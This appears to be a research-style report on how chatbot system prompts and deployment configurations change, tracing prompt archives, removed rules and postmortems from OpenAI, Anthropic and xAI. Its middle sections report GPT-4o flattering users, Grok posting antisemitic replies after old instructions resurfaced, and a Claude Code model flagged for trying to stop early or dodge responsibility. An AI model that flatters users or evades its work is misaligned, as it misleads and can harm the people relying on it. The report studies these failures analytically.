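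Change was measured by arranging successive prompts in five chains and comparing each prompt word by word with the one before it. Turnover is the number of words added plus the number removed. A replaced word counts twice, and rewording a sentence raises the total even if its meaning stays the same.

| Chain | Average turnover per step | Average net change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, official (11 steps) | 1,319 words | 362 words |
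| Claude Opus, official (8 steps) | 1,424 | 585 |
| Claude, leaked | 15,049 | 2,878 |
| ChatGPT, leaked | 9,632 | – |
| Grok | 1,940 | – |

The net figures for the official chains probably average the size of each change regardless of direction, which would mean that some releases made the prompt shorter. Eleven Sonnet steps of 362 added words each would total nearly 4,000 words, but the whole official prompt for Sonnet 4.6 has only 2,882. Either way, the average Sonnet release removed at least (1,319 − 362)/2, or about 480 words, and the average Opus release removed at least 420. Anthropic therefore cuts text from its prompts as well as adding to them, although some of these removals are only rewording.

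The leaked Claude chain has more than ten times the turnover of the official ones. Length explains much of the difference. Patsakis and colleagues could match an official prompt with a leaked one for five models, and the leaked files averaged 20,215 words against 3,080 for the official ones. Most of the extra text concerned tools. If turnover grew in proportion to length, a file 6.6 times as long would have a turnover of about 9,000 words, well short of the leaked chain's 15,000.

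Differences in how people captured the files may account for the rest. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page of the archive, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses in other chats. Two people could therefore extract accurate copies on the same day and get different texts, and a comparison would show thousands of changes that nobody had made. Patsakis and colleagues warn against treating leaked chains as production histories.

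By contrast, the official chains are reliable but incomplete. If the leaked files are roughly complete, the published text is only about 15% of what the model receives. A change to the tool instructions could alter the product's behaviour without appearing in the archive.

### Instructions in tension and references that go out of date

Patsakis and colleagues also searched each file for pairs of instructions that pull in different directions.

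| Pair found in the same file | Files (of 407) |
|---|---|
| Be concise, and be thorough | 286 |
| Avoid lists, and use lists, tables or similar formatting | 116 |
| Ask clarifying questions, and don't ask | 85 |
| Follow a safety policy, and allow unrestricted content | 15 |

These counts are weak evidence of how many prompts contradict themselves, as Patsakis and colleagues acknowledge. For example, several older Claude prompts include an instruction to give concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones. This instruction is consistent even though it contains both kinds of language.

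Tafreshipour and colleagues give a better estimate of the true rate because people checked the results. A language model flagged 205 of the 1,262 prompt changes as possibly introducing an inconsistency, and two of the researchers confirmed only 15. In one of these, a developer reduced the amount of code to generate at a time from 400 lines to 150 but left in a later instruction to generate the next 400. The furniture shop made the same kind of mistake when it updated one copy of its refund rule and forgot the other.

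The fifteen confirmed cases are 1.2% of changes, and the true figure could be higher because nobody checked the changes that the model had passed. Even a rate this low can matter in a prompt that changes often. If every change carried the same independent 1.2% risk and nobody repaired the results, a prompt would have a 45% chance of containing at least one inconsistency after 50 changes.

References can also go out of date without any edit. Patsakis and colleagues counted details that could later become wrong, such as web addresses, dates, version numbers and model names. The prompt for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, had the most, with 922 in 34,900 words. Many were repeats, since the 753 mentions of models used only 15 distinct names.

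Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the archive's page for one model, includes a statement that did go out of date. The prompt of 16 April describes Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's most advanced model. The next published version, dated 30 October, describes it as belonging to an earlier generation. Fable 5.1, from the tier above Opus, was available by 2 September, so the old statement was wrong for at least eight weeks unless Anthropic made a correction that it didn't publish. The error was minor, but Lehman predicted this kind of decline for programs that stay the same while the world around them changes.

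### Corrective instructions that came and went

Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks Anthropic's prompts, compared them to warning signs, which are usually a hint that somebody once did something foolish. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) suggests that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do wrong. Breunig similarly reads the leaked Claude prompt as full of hotfixes.

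Much of the text doesn't fit that description. Patsakis and colleagues classified about 58% of the words in their collection as tool instructions and only about 5% as safety policy. The classifier was right on just 35 of the 48 passages in an automated check, but the gap is large enough to remain despite many errors. Tool instructions mostly document features, although some may also have begun as fixes.

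The short rules about style and known weaknesses fit the hotfix interpretation better. Readers can trace several of these rules from one model to another using Anthropic's *System prompts*, an earlier single-page edition of the archive, and Willison's later comparisons.

| Instruction | Present in the prompt for | Absent from the prompt for |
|---|---|---|
| Don't open with "Certainly" | Early Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.5 of October 2024 |
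| Don't use phrases such as "I aim to be direct" | Sonnet 3.5 of October 2024 | Opus 4 |
| Number each item when counting words or letters | Sonnet 3.5 of October 2024 | Opus 4 |
| Don't open by praising the question | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Donald Trump is the current US president | Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
| Avoid "genuinely" and "honestly" | Opus 4.6, then Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.7 |

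Breunig noticed the counting rule in a leaked prompt. The official Opus 4 prompt omits the rule, which supports the observation that Anthropic dropped it, but not Breunig's explanation that training had absorbed the fix.

The reason for removal is clearest for the line about the president. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) covers an update that Anthropic published on 16 April. Earlier models had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, but their training data ended too early to cover his new presidency properly, so without the line they would deny that he was president. Opus 4.7 had reliable knowledge up to January 2026, so it no longer needed the patch.

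The same update removed the ban on "genuinely" and "honestly". Willison presumes this was because the new model no longer overused them. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) reports that the ban was back by September in the prompt for Fable 5.1, now with an explanation that such words sound disingenuous. The newer model may have picked up the habit again, or the problem may never have fully gone away. Either way, developers who delete a patch have good reason to keep the test for the fault it addressed.

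Four of the rules in the table concern stock phrases that make a model sound eager, flattering or sincere. The succession resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, in which a system blocked from one behavior shifts to the most similar one still allowed. However, the model changed along with the prompt each time, so training could have produced every new habit independently of the rules. Running an old model with the later prompts would help separate the two explanations.

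Removal from the archive also doesn't prove that Anthropic stopped using an instruction. The prompt for Fable 5 told the model to give abusive users one warning before ending the conversation. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention the tool for ending conversations, but when Willison asked the model about it, the reply described detailed rules for its use and attributed them to a separate block of instructions outside the core prompt. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that it publishes only part of the text, so Anthropic may have moved the instruction to an unpublished part.

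That uncertainty matters more when a deleted rule protected users. Willison published an AI-written summary of the Fable 5.1 changes, which lists several removed rules meant to discourage emotional dependence, such as a ban on inviting the user to keep talking. Anthropic may have trained the behaviour into the model, moved the rules elsewhere or decided that they did more harm than good. The effect on the safety margin could be quite different in each case, and the text doesn't show which one applies.

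### New rules for an old model

Most of these comparisons involve a change of model as well as a change of prompt. The page for Opus 4.7 is more useful because Anthropic revised the prompt while the model kept the same name and identifier. Between April and October 2026, Anthropic shortened many sentences and replaced two sections about when to act and when to look for tools with a single one. It also added several rules:

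- The model should help by default and refuse only when there is a specific risk of serious harm.
- The existing ban on help with weapons now explicitly covers conventional ones, and the model should consider what a whole conversation adds up to.
- For children's over-the-counter medicines, the model should take the dose from the product's label and never from memory.

The revision of 9 November changed little besides the names of newer models and the description of their safeguards.

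The first rule encourages the model to help, and the second gives it more reasons to refuse. If both work as intended, then in Rasmussen's terms the first reduces the safety margin and the second restores it. The text can't show which effect is larger.

The new rule about medicine also shows how a specific patch can conflict with an older general rule. If a parent gives neither the child's age nor weight, the model should ask for both, but another rule in the prompt is to avoid asking more than one question per reply. A sensible model will ask for both in one sentence, so this is at most a soft conflict of the kind Elder and colleagues studied, though an automatic search could not detect that.

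An addition doesn't by itself show that an incident prompted it. The weapons rule includes the warning that "a correct earlier refusal should not be reversed by an emotional appeal", which sounds like a response to an incident, but a red team (people hired to attack the system) could have found the weakness before any user did. The evidence for a trigger is better for the song lyrics rule in Fable 5.1. As Willison points out, it appeared within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics. The timing makes a connection likely, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed one.

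A rule in one model's prompt may also have been written for a different model. In November 2025, Anthropic told Claude in the prompt for the new Opus 4.5 that it need not apologise to rude users, and added the same rule to the existing prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 (Willison, 2025). A reworded version was in the Opus 4.7 prompt by April 2026. The same shorter version then appeared in the prompts for Fable 5.1 in September and Opus 4.7 in October. Such a rule may be a product-wide policy or a fix for one model that Anthropic copied to the others, so a single prompt is not a reliable list of that model's own past mistakes.

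### Measurements of behaviour over time

Records of behaviour, by contrast, can show that a product changed without showing what its developer did. The best-known early example is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same questions. In the paper's first release, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model had become less capable.

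The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. They found that the March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, while the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. The change in score therefore reflected a different default answer and was almost no evidence about mathematical ability. They raised a similar objection to the programming test, in which the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which stopped it from running directly, and the test didn't check whether the code was correct.

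Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers to the test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would produce. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The critics were right that a change in behavior is different from a loss of ability, but the distinction matters less to a customer whose software depended on the old behavior. If that software needs bare code, an update that makes the model add formatting marks causes a regression, even if the model now writes better code.

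In the safety tests, GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. With only two dates and no list of what OpenAI changed between them, neither change can be attributed to a particular patch, let alone to an accumulation of patches.

Later measurements tie behaviour more closely to known edits, but they cover few cases. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to run prompts from before and after documented changes in 101 projects, but only seven projects had usable tests or example inputs. The new prompt had the intended effect in four of them, left the output unchanged in two, and changed it in a way the developer hadn't intended in one. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate. The more important result is that the other 94 projects offered no practical way to check what a prompt change had done.

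Chishti and colleagues had the reverse problem in their 2026 trial. They could rerun their tests but could not see whether the provider had changed anything.

### Connecting patches to harm

A dated archive of prompts can show what a developer changed and roughly when, but it seldom shows why and can't show what effect the change had. Repeated tests can show an effect, but not its cause if the provider changed the weights, the prompt and the harness between two tests. Combining the two helps only if the other configuration items stay the same or someone has recorded how they changed.

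None of the studies described here links the number of patches in a deployed system to a measured loss of safety. Patsakis and colleagues measured only the text of prompts and left open whether differences between prompts alter behaviour. Even with safety scores, their official chains wouldn't settle whether patches reduce safety. When a step introduces both a new prompt and a new model, either could cause a decline in safety. Steps that revise an existing model's prompt largely avoid this problem, but the two chains have only 11 and 8 steps in total, and the steps aren't labelled as incident-driven patches or planned changes.

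The Opus 4.7 archive would allow a better test. Anthropic's updates to its app prompts don't apply to its API, where customers write their own system prompts. A researcher could run the same model with the April and October prompts and compare its answers to dangerous requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and ordinary questions. Adding the new rules to the April prompt one at a time, and removing them from the October prompt the same way, would separate the effects of single rules from those of combinations. The results would describe only the core prompt, not the full product, because the tool instructions are unpublished.

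## What OpenAI and Anthropic reported after failed updates

Developers know more than outsiders about why they changed a product and what went wrong, and they occasionally publish an explanation. OpenAI published one in May 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic published one in September 2025 and another in April 2026, each after weeks of complaints about Claude. The three accounts describe seven faults, including one that an earlier patch had hidden for eight months.

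### GPT-4o and flattery

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. For an update, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one new model and tested that.

The training relied on *reward signals*, which are scores for different qualities of a reply, such as accuracy, safety and popularity with users. The model writes replies to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together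 they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 4 points above a flattering one. A signal based on thumbs-up clicks scores the flattering reply 3 points higher, and a signal that rewards the use of remembered details scores it 2 points higher. If the developer adds only one of the new signals, the honest reply still wins, by 1 point or by 2. If the developer adds both, the flattering reply wins by 1. Testing each signal separately would show the honest reply still ahead. Its smaller lead would be a warning, since the thumbs-up signal alone cuts it from 4 points to 1, but only a test for flattery could measure that lead.

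OpenAI did not require new models to pass such a test. The results looked good in its standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while others kept the old one. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but employees later gave a less forgiving account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the new version, known internally as HH. The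 accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but they agree that OpenAI received one and gave more weight to the usage figures.

It is less certain that a combination of changes caused the flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. If that is right, one badly weighted change caused most of the flattery. Training the same model without the thumbs signal would help show whether one change or a combination was responsible, but none of these accounts mentions such a test.

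### A quick patch and an imperfect rollback

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) published the wording before and after the Sunday patch. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee announced that the original system prompt had caused the problem and that the company had found an antidote. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about vibes was not to blame and that the new text was a temporary workaround. The employee had blamed the wrong configuration item, which is an easy mistake when a new prompt reduces a fault that came from the weights. The Decoder's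 *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that prompting alone could not reverse flattery once training had built it into the model.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG had also improved at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by returning to an older version. The rollback therefore removed the latest regression but kept a milder one from the update before. The furniture shop would have the same problem if its chatbot exceeded the 2.0% limit and the shop went back one version, to 1.8%, when the approved baseline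 was 0.8%.

Two successive updates both increased flattery, which is the closest this episode comes to accumulated harm. OpenAI has published no scores showing how much each update contributed. The HH version was fully deployed for about four days. The milder fault probably lasted until August, when GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it, became the default.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not tie these cases to particular versions, and case reports cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. If the flattery contributed, four days of HH are unlikely to account for most of them. OpenAI later conceded in *Optimizing ChatGPT* that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional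 dependency.

### How a workaround hid a compiler fault

The faults in Anthropic's first report came from the hardware and software that run a finished model, not from its weights, as the flattery did. Anthropic serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces one fault to Google's chips, called TPUs, and to the sampling code that runs on them.

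Claude writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The sampling code excludes unlikely tokens and picks at random from the rest, choosing more likely ones more often. When a setting called temperature is zero, the code should always pick the most likely token.

In December 2024, engineers found that the code on TPUs occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. They added a workaround for that case.

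In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers traced the problem to rounding. The model calculates probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, converts some steps to a more precise 32-bit format because they run faster that way. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4000, both round to about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format, so a 16-bit step treats them as tied while a 32-bit step ranks one above the other. When two steps ranked the tokens differently, the most likely token could be dropped from the list of candidates.

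The engineers rewrote the sampling code so the steps would agree. Because they believed they had fixed the root cause, they also removed the December workaround. The new code went live on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates).

Removing the December workaround exposed a different fault that it had been hiding by accident. To save time, the sampling code used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens, where they hardly matter. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and lost the most likely token, but only with certain model configurations and certain *batch sizes* (the number of requests a chip handles together).

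The fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the pattern. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. It then replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which turned out to slow the system much less than it once had.

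This is the clearest reported case of a patch masking a fault, and Anthropic's report includes a short program that reproduces the compiler bug. The case also shows the limits of a change record. An accurate entry for the December workaround would have described a fix for dropped tokens at temperature zero, but it could not have included the fact that the workaround also masked the compiler bug, because nobody knew that.

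An ablation might not have helped either. If the engineers had removed only the workaround from the old code, the most likely token would have started disappearing again, as they would have expected from the rounding problem they already knew about. For the test to help, they would have had to fix the rounding first, then compare the system with and without the workaround at many batch sizes.

Here the harm followed the removal of a patch, so removing patches also carries risks. It is harder to say whether the workaround did more harm than good. It protected customers from the deeper fault for eight months, but it also meant that Anthropic discovered that fault in the same weeks as two others, when it was hardest to recognise.

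### The two other faults of August 2025

The first of the other faults began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long ones. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

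About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. A low rate per request can affect a large share of users. At 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The requests were not independent, though. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, and some users were affected much more than others. The misrouting rate peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

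The second fault began on 25 August with an incorrect setting on the TPU servers. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic gave no rate for this fault or for the compiler bug.

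Anthropic already used staged rollouts, benchmarks and spot checks, but none of them caught the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its benchmark scores barely changed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Customers reported different symptoms on different platforms, and the early August reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August.

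Anthropic also had no clear way of connecting complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately suspect the traffic change made that day, because such changes were routine. Status accounting should prevent this kind of failure. Anthropic could reconstruct the sequence afterwards, so it evidently had the dates, but the people reading the complaints did not get them in time.

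### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, made it worse without altering the model's weights. In March, Anthropic lowered the tool's reasoning effort and began clearing old reasoning from idle sessions. In April, it limited the length of replies.

Anthropic had set reasoning effort to high when it launched Opus 4.6 in February. After the complaints about frozen screens, it tested medium effort, which made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. It made medium the default on 4 March and told users through a notice in the product. People soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added startup reminders and a new selector to make the setting easier to find, but most users left it on medium. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

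The fault in clearing old reasoning began on 26 March. The software keeps a record of Claude's earlier reasoning so that Claude can refer back to why it made a particular edit. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead it deleted old reasoning again with every new message, so the model kept working with less and less record of what it was trying to do. The repeated deletions also stopped the software from reusing stored copies of the conversation, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

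This fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own everyday use of the tool. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to find: an internal-only trial of message handling and a change to how the tool displayed the model's reasoning. The display change happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Again, one change had hidden a fault in another. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

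Anthropic made the third change for Opus 4.7, which it had not yet released. The model tended to write at length, so the company added limits to the prompt of 25 words between actions and 100 words for most final replies. The limits shipped with the model on 16 April and also applied to two older models. They caused a 3% loss on one evaluation, which weeks of testing had missed. Engineers found the loss only while investigating the earlier complaints, when they tested the effect of removing individual lines from the prompt, using a broader set of evaluations. They removed the limits on 20 April.

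Anthropic wrote that the limits did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", but it did not name those changes, and its ablations do not show whether the limits would have done harm alone. The size of the loss is also uncertain. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure covers defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, and may include the effects of all three changes, while the 3% applies to the length limits alone on a single evaluation, so neither figure can be taken as the total harm.

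### Why users saw a vague decline

The three changes affected different people at different times. Someone who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until Anthropic introduced the length limits on 16 April. Someone who used the default setting and returned to the previous day's session every morning would have had a model that reasoned less from 4 March and also forgot earlier work from 26 March. Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April but did not fix the forgetting until 10 April, so in between, that person could reasonably have concluded that nothing had been fixed. The length limits would then have affected them too from 16 April.

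Only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days. Because of the third, the problems continued to look like a single decline that came and went. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation or reproduce the problems in its own tests.

All three changes cut the number of tokens Claude had to process or produce. Anthropic's stated reasons were speed, lower costs for customers and less wordy replies. Nolan reports widespread speculation that the real reason was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that demand had strained its infrastructure, but said the faults had specific technical causes and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Rasmussen's account of drift towards an unseen boundary fits either explanation, because it requires only steady pressure to save effort or money. However, the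 changes mostly put code quality at risk, and Anthropic reported no measurement of safety.

### Laurenzo's analysis of session logs

Before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a long public complaint. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Laurenzo used an analysis of more than 6,800 coding sessions to argue that Claude Code had been getting worse since about February. The full text is in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote using one programmer's logs from 30 January to 1 April.

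The analysis counted how often the model read files before changing them, and how often the programmer had to interrupt.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Interruptions per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Anyone who works with the tool would notice changes in behaviour this large. But their timing fits Anthropic's explanation poorly. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, before any of the three changes. The logs end one week after the fault in clearing old reasoning began and two weeks before the length limits were introduced. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* overstates the match when it concludes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely"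 with the three causes.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team offered another explanation on 6 April in *Issue*, a discussion of the complaint on the website Hacker News. Anthropic had switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason, when it launched Opus 4.6 on 9 February. Either the switch or the new model itself could account for a decline in mid-February. Cherny also defended medium effort as the best balance for most users, one day before Anthropic stopped using it as the default.

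A few minutes before Cherny's comment, a participant who claimed to have written the analysis posted that the decline had continued with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. If those settings applied throughout the logs, neither change explains the decline, and the fault in clearing old reasoning can have affected only the last week. There may have been another cause that Anthropic has not reported, or the programmer's work may have changed.

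In February the programmer ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, and by early March was running five to ten or more across ten projects. Logged requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The analysis attributes much of the increase to wasted effort by a degraded model, but it has no comparison group to separate this waste from the effect of taking on more work. The early baseline is also small. If 72 edits were 6.2% of the total, that period had only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March.

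The analysis's most widely reported figure is weaker still. It comes from a script that the programmer wrote to catch the model trying to stop early or avoid responsibility, which fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The programmer wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so it probably wasn't running during the good weeks and would have missed any earlier cases.

A central claim of the analysis was that Claude's reasoning had become shorter. Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning from saved logs in March, so the analysis estimated its length from a digital signature attached to each block. Where the reasoning was still visible, its length correlated closely with the signature (0.97). By this estimate, the median length had fallen 67% by late February, before Anthropic hid any reasoning. Cherny confirmed that hiding the text did not reduce the reasoning, and did not dispute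 the earlier fall. The logs are useful evidence that something changed for one heavy user in February, but they cannot confirm Anthropic's account of March and April.

### What the seven faults have in common

Times in the table run from the date a change reached customers. For the GPT-4o update, that is the end of the rollout.

| Change | Reaction to an incident? | Configuration item | Interaction with other changes | Time to detection | Time to correction |
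|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o update | No, a planned upgrade | Weights | Suspected, among several training changes | 2 days | About 4 days |
| **Anthropic, August 2025** | | | | | |
| Misrouted requests | None reported | Request routing | A traffic change made it up to 20 times as common | About 3 weeks or more | 30 days; 44 on all platforms |
| Stray characters | No, a faulty setting | Serving hardware | None reported | Up to 8 days | 8 days |
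| New sampling code | Yes, a repair of the December fault | Sampling code | Removing a workaround exposed a compiler bug | Up to 10 days | 9–10 days on Haiku 3.5; 17–18 on Opus 3 |
| **Anthropic, spring 2026** | | | | | |
| Lower reasoning effort | Yes, complaints about frozen screens | Harness | None reported | Complaints began soon after release | 34 days |
| Clearing old reasoning | No, an efficiency change | Harness | Two experiments hid the fault from staff | Over a week | 15 days |
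| Length limits | No, preparation for a new model | System prompt | Other prompt changes, not named | Up to 4 days | 4 days |

Only two of the seven changes were clearly incident-driven patches. The rest were mostly upgrades, efficiency measures or mistakes in settings, so the reports are better evidence about the risks of frequent change than about those of reacting to incidents. Of the two patches, the lower reasoning effort was a bad decision that did harm on its own, while the new sampling code did harm only because of an earlier patch and a bug which that patch had hidden.

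Interactions are more common in the table, where five of the seven faults involved a reported or suspected one. These usually required only two or three changes, several of which took effect within weeks of each other. None of the reports describes a long series of patches in which each was riskier than the last. Developers may also prefer to explain a failure by an interaction because it leaves no single decision to blame, although OpenAI did admit that it was wrong to release the model.

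The strength of the evidence varies with the configuration item. Anthropic's account of the compiler bug is close to a demonstration, because engineers can reproduce a bug in sampling code with a short program and show that a fix removes it. OpenAI's explanation of its model's flattering personality is a plausible hypothesis, but it is harder to confirm because each test requires retraining a model.

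Both companies chose what to publish, and did so after public embarrassment. Nolan reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong with Claude Code, then that some of the changes had been made to benefit users, before it published the full explanation in late April. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share so much technical detail. The companies would probably not have reported a fault that few customers noticed, so the seven reported faults are a minimum for these periods.

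Changes that went well are just as hard to count. OpenAI used a short release note to record a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that made replies easier to read, with fewer bullet points. Outsiders cannot tell from the note whether complaints prompted the update or what tests it passed. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April 2026 to version 2.1.116 on 20 April, which allows for up to 15 releases in ten days. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that one of them fixed a crash in a permission window. Anthropic's report identifies one harmful change from those ten days, the length limits, but the public record does not show how many of the other changes were made in response to incidents.

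## Repeated incidents and fixes at Grok and Waymo

Most of the faults that OpenAI and Anthropic reported ended within weeks. Testing for the accumulation of patches in the field requires a longer record of a single system, in which an incident leads to a fix and another incident follows. Such records exist for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, and for Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company.

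When another incident follows a fix, the fix may have failed, covered too narrow a case, or caused a new fault. Only the last is direct evidence that patching does harm, since the other two show only that repair is hard.

### Grok's prompt edits of February and May 2025

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the line, and Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said an employee had added it without asking for approval. He described openness as a safeguard because users had been able to read the prompt and complain.

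On 14 May, Grok began raising false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI said an employee had bypassed its code review, but did not name the person or disclose the change. This time the company promised specific controls: publishing Grok's prompts publicly on GitHub, stopping employees from editing the prompt without review, and having staff monitor the answers around the clock.

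Change control failed both times. In February, one employee could apparently propose, approve and carry out an edit alone, which breaks the NIST handbook's rule that someone else must vet changes. In May, xAI had a review process, but its software let an employee skip it. Publishing the prompts could not have prevented either edit, because users see a prompt only after it is live.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions

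At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that runs before Grok receives a user's post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change unexpectedly restored deprecated instructions. Dataconomy (2025) reports that these included lines telling Grok to "tell it like it is" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok answered extremist posts in kind, publishing antisemitic comments and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched it off after 16 hours.

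As in the furniture shop's refund error, a change elsewhere in the system activated an old copy of the instructions. Identification failed at xAI because nobody treated the old lines as a configuration item that could still affect users. An audit comparing the prompt xAI had approved with the text Grok was receiving could have caught the problem.

The controls promised in May were too narrow to prevent the July failure. They covered employees editing the prompt, but the July failure didn't require an edit. Publishing the prompt didn't help either, because the old lines came from elsewhere in the code. However, there is no sign that the May controls caused the failure.

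It is also uncertain how much of the failure the old lines explain. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added an instruction to the published prompt that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On 9 July, Musk gave another explanation, saying that Grok had been too compliant with users' requests. In its later statement, xAI said it had used ablations to identify the lines responsible, but it didn't publish the results. Ablations alone could not show whether the old lines did harm only in combination with the new instruction.

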